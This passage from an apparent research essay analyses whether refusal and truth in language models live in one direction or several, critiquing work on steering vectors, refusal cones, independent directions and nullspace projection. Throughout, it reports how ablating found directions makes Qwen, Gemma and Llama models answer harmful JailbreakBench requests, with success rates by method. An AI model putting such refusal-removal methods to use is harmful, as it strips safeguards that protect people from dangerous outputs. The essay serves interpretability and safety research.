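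Vectors 9 and 22, the two MELBO vectors that suppressed refusal in Qwen-14B-Chat, are a better case because the search that found them did not optimize for matching effects. A reader of Mack and Turner's post predicted that these orthogonal vectors would change later activations in similar directions. The changes had a cosine similarity of 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the model's reply.

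For comparison, the average similarity across all pairs of the 32 vectors in that experiment was 0.25, and most of those vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Some of the overlap between vectors 9 and 22 may therefore be a general reaction to being steered. But 0.52 is about twice the average, and the higher figure comes from the point where the model is about to either refuse or comply. The two vectors plausibly put the model in a common state there.

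The vectors could all make the model comply without sharing a component along a refusal direction at the layer where they were added. Later layers might detect two unrelated features, such as a fictional setting and an instruction to be helpful, and either could lead the model to comply. Computing each vector's cosine with a difference-in-means refusal direction from the same layer would test more directly whether the vectors share such a component.

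In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with vectors trained for mathematical reasoning. They trained the vectors one at a time, each at a different layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and rewarded correct answers. The training did not encourage the vectors to resemble one another. In most layers, a single vector raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14% to between 35% and 40%.

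Sinii and colleagues compared the average changes these vectors caused at the model's final layer. Excluding the vector trained at the final layer itself, every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. But the changes differed considerably in the middle of the network. At layer 19, for example, the change caused by the layer-10 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the vector trained at layer 19. The team concludes that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

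The low cosine alone would not rule out a single readout, because the vectors would need to share only a small component, and 0.09 is about five times the typical value for random vectors in this model's 3,584 dimensions. But the convergence at the end doesn't establish a single readout, since separate mechanisms that improve the same answers may well have similar effects just before the model outputs a word.

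### The same puzzle in classifiers

Researchers had met a version of this puzzle several years before the code vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to remove information about gender from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
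2. Remove from every vector its component along the direction the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Each new classifier uses a direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones. If gender were stored along one direction and the first classifier found it exactly, the second should fail. But Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a standard set of English word embeddings to reduce the classifier's accuracy in distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. They used 300 classifiers on the representations that BERT, an early language model, produced for biographies. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace".

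Two years later, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that removing one direction, the difference in means between the two groups of words, did in one step what took the iterative method 10 to 15 rounds. The repeated projections had also improved the embeddings on some other tests, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by removing the difference in means and then some random directions, so the improvements aren't evidence that the extra directions meant something.

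*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under the usual training losses, if and only if all the groups have the same mean. One half of the proof is fairly intuitive. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's mean, so if the means are equal, the average output is the same for every group, and any variation around that average only adds to the expected loss.

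The earlier example with three coordinates shows why ablating one direction is enough for two groups. The harmful and harmless prompts had mean activations (5, 6, 2) and (2, 2, 2), so the difference in means pointed along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating this direction turns both means into (0.32, −0.24, 2), which leaves no difference in means for a linear classifier to use.

A classifier trained in the ordinary way usually finds a direction other than the difference in means, because it also accounts for how the data vary around the means. If its direction has a cosine of *c* with that difference, removing the direction shrinks the difference to √(1 − *c*²) of its length, by the same arithmetic as ablation in the one-readout model. If each classifier had a cosine of 0.3 with the remaining difference, 62% of the original length would be left after ten rounds, and the next classifier could still find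 the concept in a direction orthogonal to the previous ten.

The number of successful classifiers is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies. When *LEACE* compared the methods on 18 parts of speech in BERT, the iterative method removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while the method based on the theorem removed 17 dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with only two values, the theorem-based method never has to remove more than one dimension, after a rescaling that equalizes the variation in different directions.

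In this proven case, one underlying difference produces a long series of orthogonal directions that all work, which makes a similar explanation of the code vectors more credible. But the classifiers only had to detect a difference in the data, while steering vectors have to change what a nonlinear network does. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear methods, and after the 35 rounds of projection a small neural network could still recover gender from the word embeddings with 85% accuracy.

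For steering, the analogy suggests starting G-W's search from a better vector, such as the difference in means between activations on code and on prose. If that vector had a cosine of 0.9 with **d**, only 19% of the total in Bessel's inequality would be left for vectors orthogonal to it. At most 152 of them could have a cosine of 0.035 or more with **d**, instead of 800.

In a similar but smaller test, Sinii and colleagues trained new reasoning vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the ones they already had. Neither matched the original's performance. We would expect this if training on the behavior had already found most of a readout direction. But they tested only two vectors, and reasoning may be harder to improve than code is to trigger.

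## What is a concept cone, and how is one found?

Rescaled averages of the code vectors also made the model write code, although G-W had not searched for mixtures that worked. To find a concept cone, researchers search from the start for a few orthogonal vectors that control the same behavior and whose mixtures all control it too.

### A corner of activation space

Wollschläger and colleagues build a cone from *k* orthogonal vectors of length 1, **b**₁, …, **b**ₖ, which they call its basis. Apart from the zero vector, the cone consists of all vectors of the form

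**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + … + λₖ**b**ₖ, with λ₁, …, λₖ ≥ 0

Every **r** in a refusal cone has to control refusal.

A one-dimensional cone is a single direction. If there are two basis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). A three-dimensional cone is like the corner of a room. The basis vectors run along the three edges that meet there, and the cone is the space between them. Its sides are flat, unlike those of an ice-cream cone. Since activation space has thousands of dimensions, even a five-dimensional cone leaves out nearly all of it.

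The coefficients have to be non-negative because a negative one reverses a vector's effect. If adding **b**₁ encourages refusal, adding −**b**₁ should discourage it. And if **b**₁ and **b**₂ encourage refusal equally, their effects cancel in **b**₁ − **b**₂. The definition sets no upper limit on the coefficients, but adding a very long vector makes the model write nonsense.

Orthogonality serves a more practical purpose. Without it, the search could return several nearly identical vectors and count each one as a new dimension.

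"Concept cone" has a second meaning. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses the term for the set of all non-negative combinations of the concept directions in a dictionary, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Different directions in this cone can represent different concepts.

### Searching for one refusal direction

Instead of averaging activations, Wollschläger and colleagues wrote down what a refusal direction should do and searched for a vector that does it. They asked for two properties:

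- **Monotonic scaling:** the more of the vector one adds, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- **Surgical ablation:** ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, but leaves its behavior on harmless requests unchanged.

The search starts from a random vector and improves it by gradient descent, while the model's weights stay fixed. At each step, it measures how far the model is from refusing harmless requests when the vector is added, and from answering harmful ones when the vector is ablated. It also uses the KL divergence to measure how much ablation changes the model's predictions on harmless requests. It adjusts the vector to reduce a weighted sum of these three measurements. The search adds the vector at only one strength, so the team checked separately, on Gemma 2 2B, that refusal rises with strength.

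That strength is the length of the difference-in-means vector from the same layer, so the results are easier to interpret than those for the code vectors, which had to be nearly three times as long as the original.

However, the search depends on the difference in means, because its training examples are responses that the same models gave with the difference-in-means direction added or ablated. The search therefore shows that other directions can reproduce the effects of this one. It may miss directions that cause refusal in some other way, as Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge.

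They ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. A separate grading model scored the responses to harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablating the new directions and ablating the difference in means gave success rates within 2.3 percentage points of each other on every model. When the team subtracted the vectors instead, the new directions averaged a 70% success rate, compared with 66% for the difference in means.

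The two kinds of direction differed more in their side effects. Ablating the difference in means lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 67.9. Across the seven models, the loss was on average 40% smaller with the new directions, though only about 10% smaller for Qwen 2.5 3B. The difference in means therefore seems to include something that affects answers about common falsehoods but isn't needed for refusal. This is a reason not to treat it as the model's refusal variable, even though ablating it suppresses refusal just as well.

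In Llama 3 8B, a direction trained only to cause refusal when added had a success rate of just 20% under ablation. Training it to also suppress refusal when ablated raised this to more than 80%. A vector can therefore cause refusal without being necessary for the model to refuse.

### From one direction to a cone

The search for a cone adjusts several basis vectors at once. At each step, it draws random directions from inside the current cone and measures the same three errors for these directions and for the basis vectors. It then adjusts the basis vectors to reduce the errors, makes them orthogonal again and rescales each to length 1.

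The search tests random mixtures of the basis vectors because the definition requires every mixture to work. It also tests the basis vectors themselves, which lie at the cone's outer edges, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that performance tends to degrade there first. Including them made the search more stable and improved the weakest directions.

They trained cones of increasing dimension, drew 256 directions from each and ablated them one at a time. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose. Performance declined faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models than in the larger ones, and in Gemma 2 2B the weakest directions became much worse at five dimensions.

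The claim of cones with "up to five dimensions" is looser than the definition suggests, because a reported cone may contain directions that fail to control refusal, including its own basis vectors. When the search finished, the team looked for a basis in which every vector controlled refusal. If there was none, they kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best under ablation.

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models support higher-dimensional concept cones because their residual streams are wider (5,120 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B version). Five orthogonal vectors fit easily in 1,536 dimensions, but a wider stream might still help by reducing interference with other features, making it easier to leave harmless behavior unchanged. Training may also matter. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training a model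 on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken the effect of ablating one direction.

Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested whether different directions in a cone suit different prompts. The team drew several directions from the model's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they generated the same number of responses with a single direction and some randomness in the wording. Varying the direction worked better when there were only a few attempts, but the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction when there were many.

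The success rate in this experiment rose with the dimension of the cone and leveled off at four. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that Gemma 2 2B probably doesn't support a larger cone, and that different directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. The poor results at five dimensions fit the first conclusion, although a better search might still find a larger cone. The second conclusion is less secure because directions also differ in how strongly they affect refusal and in their side effects, so trying several could help even if they all acted through one mechanism.

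### What would a single readout direction predict?

A cone may look like evidence that refusal has several dimensions, but the one-readout model predicts cones too. Let *c*ᵢ = **b**ᵢ · **d** be the cosine between each basis vector and the readout direction **d**. A direction **r** of length 1 in the cone then has the component

**r** · **d** = λ₁*c*₁ + … + λₖ*c*ₖ

The coefficients are non-negative and their squares add up to 1, so their sum is at least 1. If every *c*ᵢ is at least δ, then **r** · **d** is also at least δ. So if adding each basis vector at a given length causes refusal, adding any other direction in the cone at that length does too.

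The effect is strongest in the middle of the cone, where the contributions add up, and weakest at the edges. If the *k* basis vectors all have the same cosine *c* with **d**, their average direction has cosine √*k* × *c* with **d**. In a five-dimensional cone, this is about 2.2 times the cosine of a basis vector. The one-readout model therefore predicts that the basis vectors fail first, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

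It also fits the results for addition, the easier test. In the Qwen 2.5 models, adding directions sampled from a cone still caused refusal when the cone had too many dimensions for ablation to work reliably.

Ablation is more informative because the shares of a single signal that orthogonal directions remove add up to at most 100%. Ablating a direction **r** removes a share of (**r** · **d**)². The table shows the most favorable case for the one-readout model, in which **d** lies exactly in the middle of the cone.

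| Dimensions of the cone | Signal removed by the middle direction | Average over directions sampled uniformly | Signal removed by one basis vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 76% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 71% | 20% |

The average is (1 + 2(*k* − 1)/π)/*k*, which falls slowly as *k* grows, while the share removed by a basis vector falls quickly. A single readout could therefore produce roughly the pattern in the experiments, where many directions in a large cone work well and the weakest ones get worse with each added dimension.

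These cones therefore don't rule out a single readout. The best evidence against one would be a five-dimensional cone in which ablating any one basis vector almost eliminates refusal. For at least one of those vectors, ablation can remove no more than a fifth of the signal, so a single readout could explain this result only if losing a fifth were enough to stop the model from refusing. Researchers could check this by removing only a fifth of the activation's component along the best single direction they can find.

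The test should use the same layers as the original experiments, which ablated each direction throughout the network. If later layers detect the refusal signal and strengthen it, small losses can compound. For example, losing 20% of the signal at each of three stages would leave 51% of it.

### The cone search on Qwen3

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) repeated the cone search on Qwen3, a newer family of models that write out their reasoning before answering. Winninger also introduced a much faster method for finding several refusal directions.

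The faster method trains a classifier to distinguish activations on harmful prompts from activations on harmless ones. The classifier is nonlinear, so the direction in which its output changes most quickly can differ from one activation to another. The method combines these directions across the dataset, finds the orthogonal directions that most affect the classifier's output, and repeats the process with more weight on them. It works on stored activations, so it doesn't have to rerun the language model at each step. It took seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search.

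The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after ablation. Where there are three numbers, they are for ablating one, three and five directions together. The original cone experiments instead ablated sampled directions one at a time.

| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | Cone search | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67, 72, 72 | 77, 75, 96 |
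| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76, 78, 79 | 73, 72, 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52, 56, 56 | 52, 83, 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23, 28, 34 | 20, 62, 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | not run | 6, 17, 19 |

With the cone search, going from one direction to five raised the success rate by only 3 to 5 points in three of the models and by 11 points in Qwen3 8B. This seems inconsistent with the idea that each basis vector controls a large, separate part of refusal. With the faster method, five directions did far better than one in most models. Winninger concludes that a single direction is not enough for models with 8 billion or more parameters, and that larger models may encode complex behaviors in more dimensions.

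The results for the 8-billion-parameter model support the first conclusion only for the methods in the table, since a better single direction might exist. In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) weighted harmful prompts unequally when averaging them and found one direction per layer that suppressed refusal in Qwen3-8B-Base much better than the difference in means did. The results for the 14-billion-parameter model fit the second conclusion poorly. Even with five directions, the model answered only 19% of the requests, so either refusal has many more dimensions in that model or the method didn't find the right directions.

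Noise is unlikely to explain the success in the larger models. Ablating up to ten random directions did not reduce refusal in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. But in the smallest model, ablating random directions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 22% to 45%, so its high success rates are harder to interpret.

Winninger also added the directions to Qwen3 8B on harmless requests. The first direction caused refusal. The second caused refusal on some prompts but soon made the model write nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. Yet ablating the later directions along with the first greatly reduced refusal.

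This looks like the reverse of the earlier pattern, in which addition was the easier test. The later directions may carry information that is necessary but not sufficient for refusal. The one-readout model could also explain the result. If the first direction has a cosine of 0.8 with **d** and a later one has a cosine of 0.3, the later one must be nearly three times as long to push equally hard, and the language model may break down before the vector reaches that length. Winninger leaves open the simpler possibility of a mistake in the implementation.

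Measurement is also difficult, particularly for models that reason at length. Qwen3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, so Winninger turned the reasoning off when training the cones. The study used two language models to judge the final answers, and they agreed 84% of the time. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 20% and 73% is too large to dismiss as disagreement between the judges.

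### Cones for truth

If many behaviors have cones, we may learn more from them about how steering works than about refusal. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the search to simple factual statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They asked Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models whether each statement was correct and allowed only "Yes" or "No". The search looked for directions that, when added, made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and, when ablated, made it answer "No" to true ones, with little change to its responses to ordinary instructions.

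The table shows how often ablation switched correct answers, averaged over directions sampled from each cone.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

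As with refusal, the larger models generally supported more dimensions. The results for Qwen 2.5 3B show that the measured dimension depends on how good the search is. Its four-dimensional cone worked better than its two-dimensional one, even though any four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones. For example, (**b**₁ + **b**₂)/√2 and (**b**₃ + **b**₄)/√2 are orthogonal, and all their non-negative mixtures lie inside the larger cone. A better search could probably have found a two-dimensional cone that worked about as well.

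It is also doubtful that these cones are specific to truth. The search rewards "Yes" when it adds a direction and "No" when it ablates one, so a direction for agreement would score as well as one for truth. When Yu and colleagues lifted the restriction on answers, the models occasionally replied with words such as "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions seem to affect the meaning of the answer rather than one particular English word. That meaning could still be agreement, though. Asking the models whether statements are *false* would help separate the two, because the truthful answer for a false statement would then be "Yes".

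#### Suspiciously small cosines

Yu and colleagues compared the basis vectors with the difference in means for truth. In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector of each of the four cones had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it. The ten later vectors were nearly orthogonal to it, with cosines below 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. They conclude that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth and that the other vectors encode additional structure.

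The later vectors were almost certainly constructed to be orthogonal to the difference in means, so these tiny cosines are not a discovery about the model. Two unrelated vectors in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in absolute value, and fewer than one such pair in a million would have one below 10⁻⁸. Values near 10⁻⁹ are about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

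The procedure that Yu and colleagues describe would not do this. It makes the basis vectors orthogonal to one another, but they don't mention making them orthogonal to the difference in means. Making the later vectors orthogonal to the first wouldn't have the same effect, because the cosine between the first vector and the difference in means is much less than 1. An undescribed step in the code may have removed the later vectors' components along the difference in means, or the comparison may contain an error. In either case, the tiny cosines are not evidence about how the model represents truth.

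If the values are correct, the largest cosine is 0.23, so ablating any direction in the cone removes at most about 5% of the activation's component along the difference in means. Yet in the five-dimensional cone, ablation switched 97.3% of the answers on average. That would be fairly strong evidence that the answer doesn't depend only on the difference in means, though a different single readout direction, nearer the middle of the cone, could still explain the result.

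#### Other evidence on the dimension of truth

Other methods also find more than one dimension. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarizes work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They describe truth as a two-dimensional subspace in which one direction represents whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This direction has a clear interpretation, unlike the basis vectors of a truth cone.

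In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 models represent whether an answer is correct. Classifiers worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions, depending on the model, and got worse with more. The team also swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers to see which ones changed the model's prediction, and located the effect in at most five dimensions.

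Cho and colleagues don't try to interpret the individual dimensions of the subspace their method finds, because a rotated set of axes would describe it equally well. Similarly, if every direction in a cone works with a margin to spare, a slightly rotated basis gives another cone that also works. The vectors a search returns therefore need not correspond to separate concepts.

The number of dimensions may also depend on which statements researchers include. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some truth directions that apply across domains and some domain-specific ones, which were better for steering. A cone trained on cities, elements and animals may therefore not work for other kinds of truth.

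Yu and colleagues failed to find useful cones for two other traits, the sentiment of movie reviews and toxicity. The toxicity failure is little evidence about that trait's geometry, because the search needed example responses produced with one working direction, and neither of the two directions the team tried made the models write toxic text.

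## Are orthogonal refusal directions separate mechanisms?

A model might have several mechanisms that each lead to refusal, or one mechanism that many different directions can disturb. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that there are several mechanisms. Their cones can't settle the question, because a single readout direction also produces cones, so they searched for refusal directions that don't affect one another anywhere in the network.

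### What a right angle guarantees

Suppose that **r** and **v** are orthogonal vectors of length 1. Ablating **v** from an activation **x** doesn't change the component along **r**:

**r** · (**x** − (**v** · **x**)**v**) = **r** · **x** − (**v** · **x**)(**r** · **v**) = **r** · **x**

This guarantee covers only the layer where the ablation happens. The next layer computes its output from the whole activation, so a change along **v** can become a change along **r**. For example, suppose an MLP adds 2 to the second coordinate whenever the first is above 3. It turns (4, 1) into (4, 3). If we ablate the first axis beforehand, the MLP receives (0, 1) and adds nothing, so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 3. The second coordinate depends on the first even though the axes are orthogonal. Because the MLP is nonlinear, this dependence also varies with the prompt. An activation that starts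 at (2, 1) would keep its second coordinate at 1 with or without the ablation.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between real refusal directions. They searched for a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ran Gemma 2 2B on 128 harmful instructions. At every layer, they measured the cosine between each direction and the activation at the last token, with and without ablating the other direction. Ablating the new direction weakened the activation's alignment with the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened its alignment with the new one. Although the two directions are orthogonal, they are therefore poor candidates for separate mechanisms.

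### Is the ordinary angle the right measure?

There is also a more basic objection to treating right angles as a sign of independence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training doesn't determine the angles between concepts at a model's last layer. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with an output vector for that token. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every final activation by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every output vector by 3. The dot products stay the same, so the predictions do too. But the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either set of angles.

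Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product (a generalized dot product) that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary freely of each other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Their estimate is

⟨**u**, **w**⟩ = **u**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**w**

where **C** is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. With this inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts they tested in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model were nearly orthogonal. The requirement does not single out one inner product, however, and they chose a simple member of a large family.

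Critics dispute what the near-orthogonality shows. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues cite a related finding that this kind of rescaling can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

Park and colleagues' argument also applies only to the last layer, while refusal steering is usually done in the middle of the network. Ordinary length matters there because the model rescales each activation by its length before each module. But the modules can still mix orthogonal directions, so with either inner product, an experiment is still needed to show how the directions interact.

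### Directions that leave each other alone

Wollschläger and colleagues define independence by the results of such an experiment. Let **x**ₗ be the activation at layer *l* in a normal run. Let **y**ₗ be the activation when the experimenter ablates **v** at every layer, and **z**ₗ the activation when the experimenter ablates **r** instead. The directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if, for every layer in the set,

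cos(**y**ₗ, **r**) = cos(**x**ₗ, **r**) and cos(**z**ₗ, **v**) = cos(**x**ₗ, **v**)

In other words, ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations. The definition accounts for influences that pass through several layers, which orthogonality at one layer does not, but it doesn't cover refusal itself.

Exact equality is almost impossible, because ablation shortens the activation and so raises its cosine with everything orthogonal to the ablated direction. If the component along **v** is 30% as long as the whole activation, ablating it leaves √(1 − 0.09), or 95%, of the length. The cosine with **r** then rises by about 5% even if the component along **r** stays the same. (This can't explain the earlier result, in which the cosines fell.)

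The search for independent directions added a penalty for the squared changes in both cosines. The penalty covered only the first 90% of the layers, because applying it too close to the output constrained the model's answers too much. The team found five directions one at a time, and each had to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions already found. Because results varied a lot between runs, they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that best suppressed refusal on validation prompts.

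Several of these directions suppressed refusal significantly better than random vectors when ablated alone. This is a weak test, since the search had trained them to suppress refusal. The first had a success rate of roughly 36%, compared with 53% to 79.7% for the difference in means across the seven models, and later ones were weaker. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the search gets harder as constraints accumulate, or that a model has only a limited number of independent refusal directions. Optimized input text could also weaken the first independent direction in the activations, so at least some inputs affect it.

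Wollschläger and colleagues' main evidence for separate mechanisms comes from ablating the directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each added direction. With four directions, it exceeded the rate for the difference in means, and further directions raised it by less. Ablating difference-in-means vectors from several layers together did not improve the success rate. The team concludes that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal, not different manifestations of a single mechanism.

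### Why independence doesn't imply several mechanisms

Refusal directions could be independent of each other and still feed one later variable. Similarly, two smoke detectors can be wired to the same alarm, even though unplugging one doesn't affect the other's reading.

Suppose an activation is (1, 1, 10), and the model refuses when the sum of the first two coordinates is above 1.5. Ablating the first axis gives (0, 1, 10). The activation's cosine with the second axis barely changes, from 0.0990 to 0.0995, and by symmetry the same holds with the axes swapped. As long as later layers don't make one coordinate depend on the other, the two axes are almost perfectly independent by the definition. Yet ablating either one lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and stops the refusal.

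By definition, the independent directions can't work mainly by weakening the difference in means in the first 90% of the network, as the merely orthogonal direction did. If they share a later variable, it must lie along some other direction or appear only in the last few layers.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, describe a model in which several directions seem to contribute to one variable. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. They then decomposed the resulting changes in its activations into orthogonal directions. In the later layers, one dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

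Pan and colleagues used an attribution method to estimate how much several layer-14 directions contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. The largest layer-14 direction scored 0.517. A direction that responded to words such as "Imagine" and "fictional" scored −0.108, so it worked against refusal, and two others had small positive scores. These scores come from only one handwritten prompt and not from ablating the layer-14 directions. Wollschläger and colleagues cite this work as further evidence for multiple independent refusal directions, but the results are equally consistent with several inputs to one refusal variable.

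#### What the joint ablations show

The steady gains from ablating more directions are also consistent with a single signal. The independent directions should be nearly orthogonal, because ablating **v** immediately changes the component along **r** by (**v** · **x**)(**r** · **v**), and the search penalizes that change. Under the one-readout model, ablating *k* orthogonal directions that each have a cosine of *c* with the readout direction **d** removes a share *kc*² of the signal, so each added direction should remove a further share. The gains should shrink once the model refuses only a few requests.

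The failure of the extra difference-in-means vectors is also unsurprising if vectors from nearby layers point in similar directions, because a second vector would then remove little that the first had not already removed.

The result at four directions is some evidence against the one-readout model. If refusal depends only on the share of the signal that remains, four independent directions that work as well as the difference in means must remove at least as large a share. All five vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their shares add up to at most about 100%, and the difference in means can remove no more than about half the signal. Ablating it still raised the success rate in Gemma 2 2B from 2.5% to 78.6%. A single readout could explain this only if losing half the signal, perhaps at several layers in turn, is enough to stop most refusals.

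A direct test would be to look for one mixture of the directions that works as well as ablating them all. In the one-readout model, such a mixture always exists. If the directions **b**₁, …, **b**ₖ have cosines *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ with **d**, the mixture is

**p** = (*c*₁**b**₁ + … + *c*ₖ**b**ₖ) / √(*c*₁² + … + *c*ₖ²)

The cosine between **p** and **d** is √(*c*₁² + … + *c*ₖ²), so ablating **p** alone removes the same share of the signal as ablating all *k* directions. With only four or five directions, it is possible to search their mixtures thoroughly. If every mixture did much worse than the joint ablation, that would be good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the joint ablation with the difference in means, which is not a mixture of the independent directions.

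#### The shared training examples

As in the cone search, every direction was trained to reproduce responses generated using the difference in means. This encourages similar effects near the output even if the earlier computations differ, so the directions are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. To find mechanisms the search may have missed, Wollschläger and colleagues suggest using more varied targets, or rewarding a direction based on a judge's assessment of the answer instead of how well it matches a fixed text.

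### Tracing the effects through the network

Cheng and colleagues compared mechanisms more directly by identifying the connections inside the model that carry each vector's effect. They studied the difference in means and two vectors trained on example responses, adding each at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of the 8,790 connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector on the model's token choices. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

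The vectors also seem to rely on some of the same activation coordinates. In Gemma 2 2B, Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of a vector's coordinates to zero and kept most of its effect. The coordinates that mattered for different vectors overlapped more often than chance would predict.

This is fairly strong evidence that quite different vectors can steer refusal through one mechanism. However, it doesn't refute Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion, for several reasons:

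- Even a cosine of 0.10 is well above the typical value of about 0.02 for random vectors in these models, and nobody had selected the vectors for representational independence.
- Some of the training examples for the two learned vectors came from steering with the difference in means, so this experiment has a similar problem with shared targets.
- The vectors were added or subtracted, which shows what they can drive but not which signals the model needs in order to refuse.

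Repeating the comparison with the independent directions from Gemma 2 2B would be more informative. If these directions act through the same connections soon after the intervention layer, they probably belong to one mechanism. If their paths stay separate until just before the output, it would be more reasonable to call them separate mechanisms.

Researchers could also look for the shared variable itself. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes a suitable method, applied to a task about months. The experimenters ablated an earlier representation at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, let the model run normally from there, and measured a later representation at every layer after that. The later representation normally emerges around layer 18, but after the ablation it did not emerge there and recovered only partly in later layers. For refusal, one could ablate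 each independent direction at a single layer and check whether the same later quantity falls each time. Restoring that quantity should then bring refusal back, whichever direction was ablated.

An easier test would be to ablate each direction separately and compare which requests the model stops refusing. If all the ablations weaken one signal, each should mostly let through the requests closest to the refusal threshold first. If the directions belong to mechanisms for different kinds of request, each ablation should let through a different set.

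Not every test of interaction can tell these possibilities apart. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applied two directions related to moral reasoning in both orders and measured how much the order mattered. The difference was 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 random pairs. The paper interprets this lower value as a sign of independent pathways. But about 8 of the 100 random pairs depended less on the order, so the result isn't very unusual. The order also shouldn't matter if both directions simply add to the same variable.

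### Backup features

Ablation experiments are also complicated because a model may compensate for what an experimenter removes, which researchers call the hydra effect. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found signs of it in refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to look for small sets of latents whose ablation made the models comply with harmful requests.

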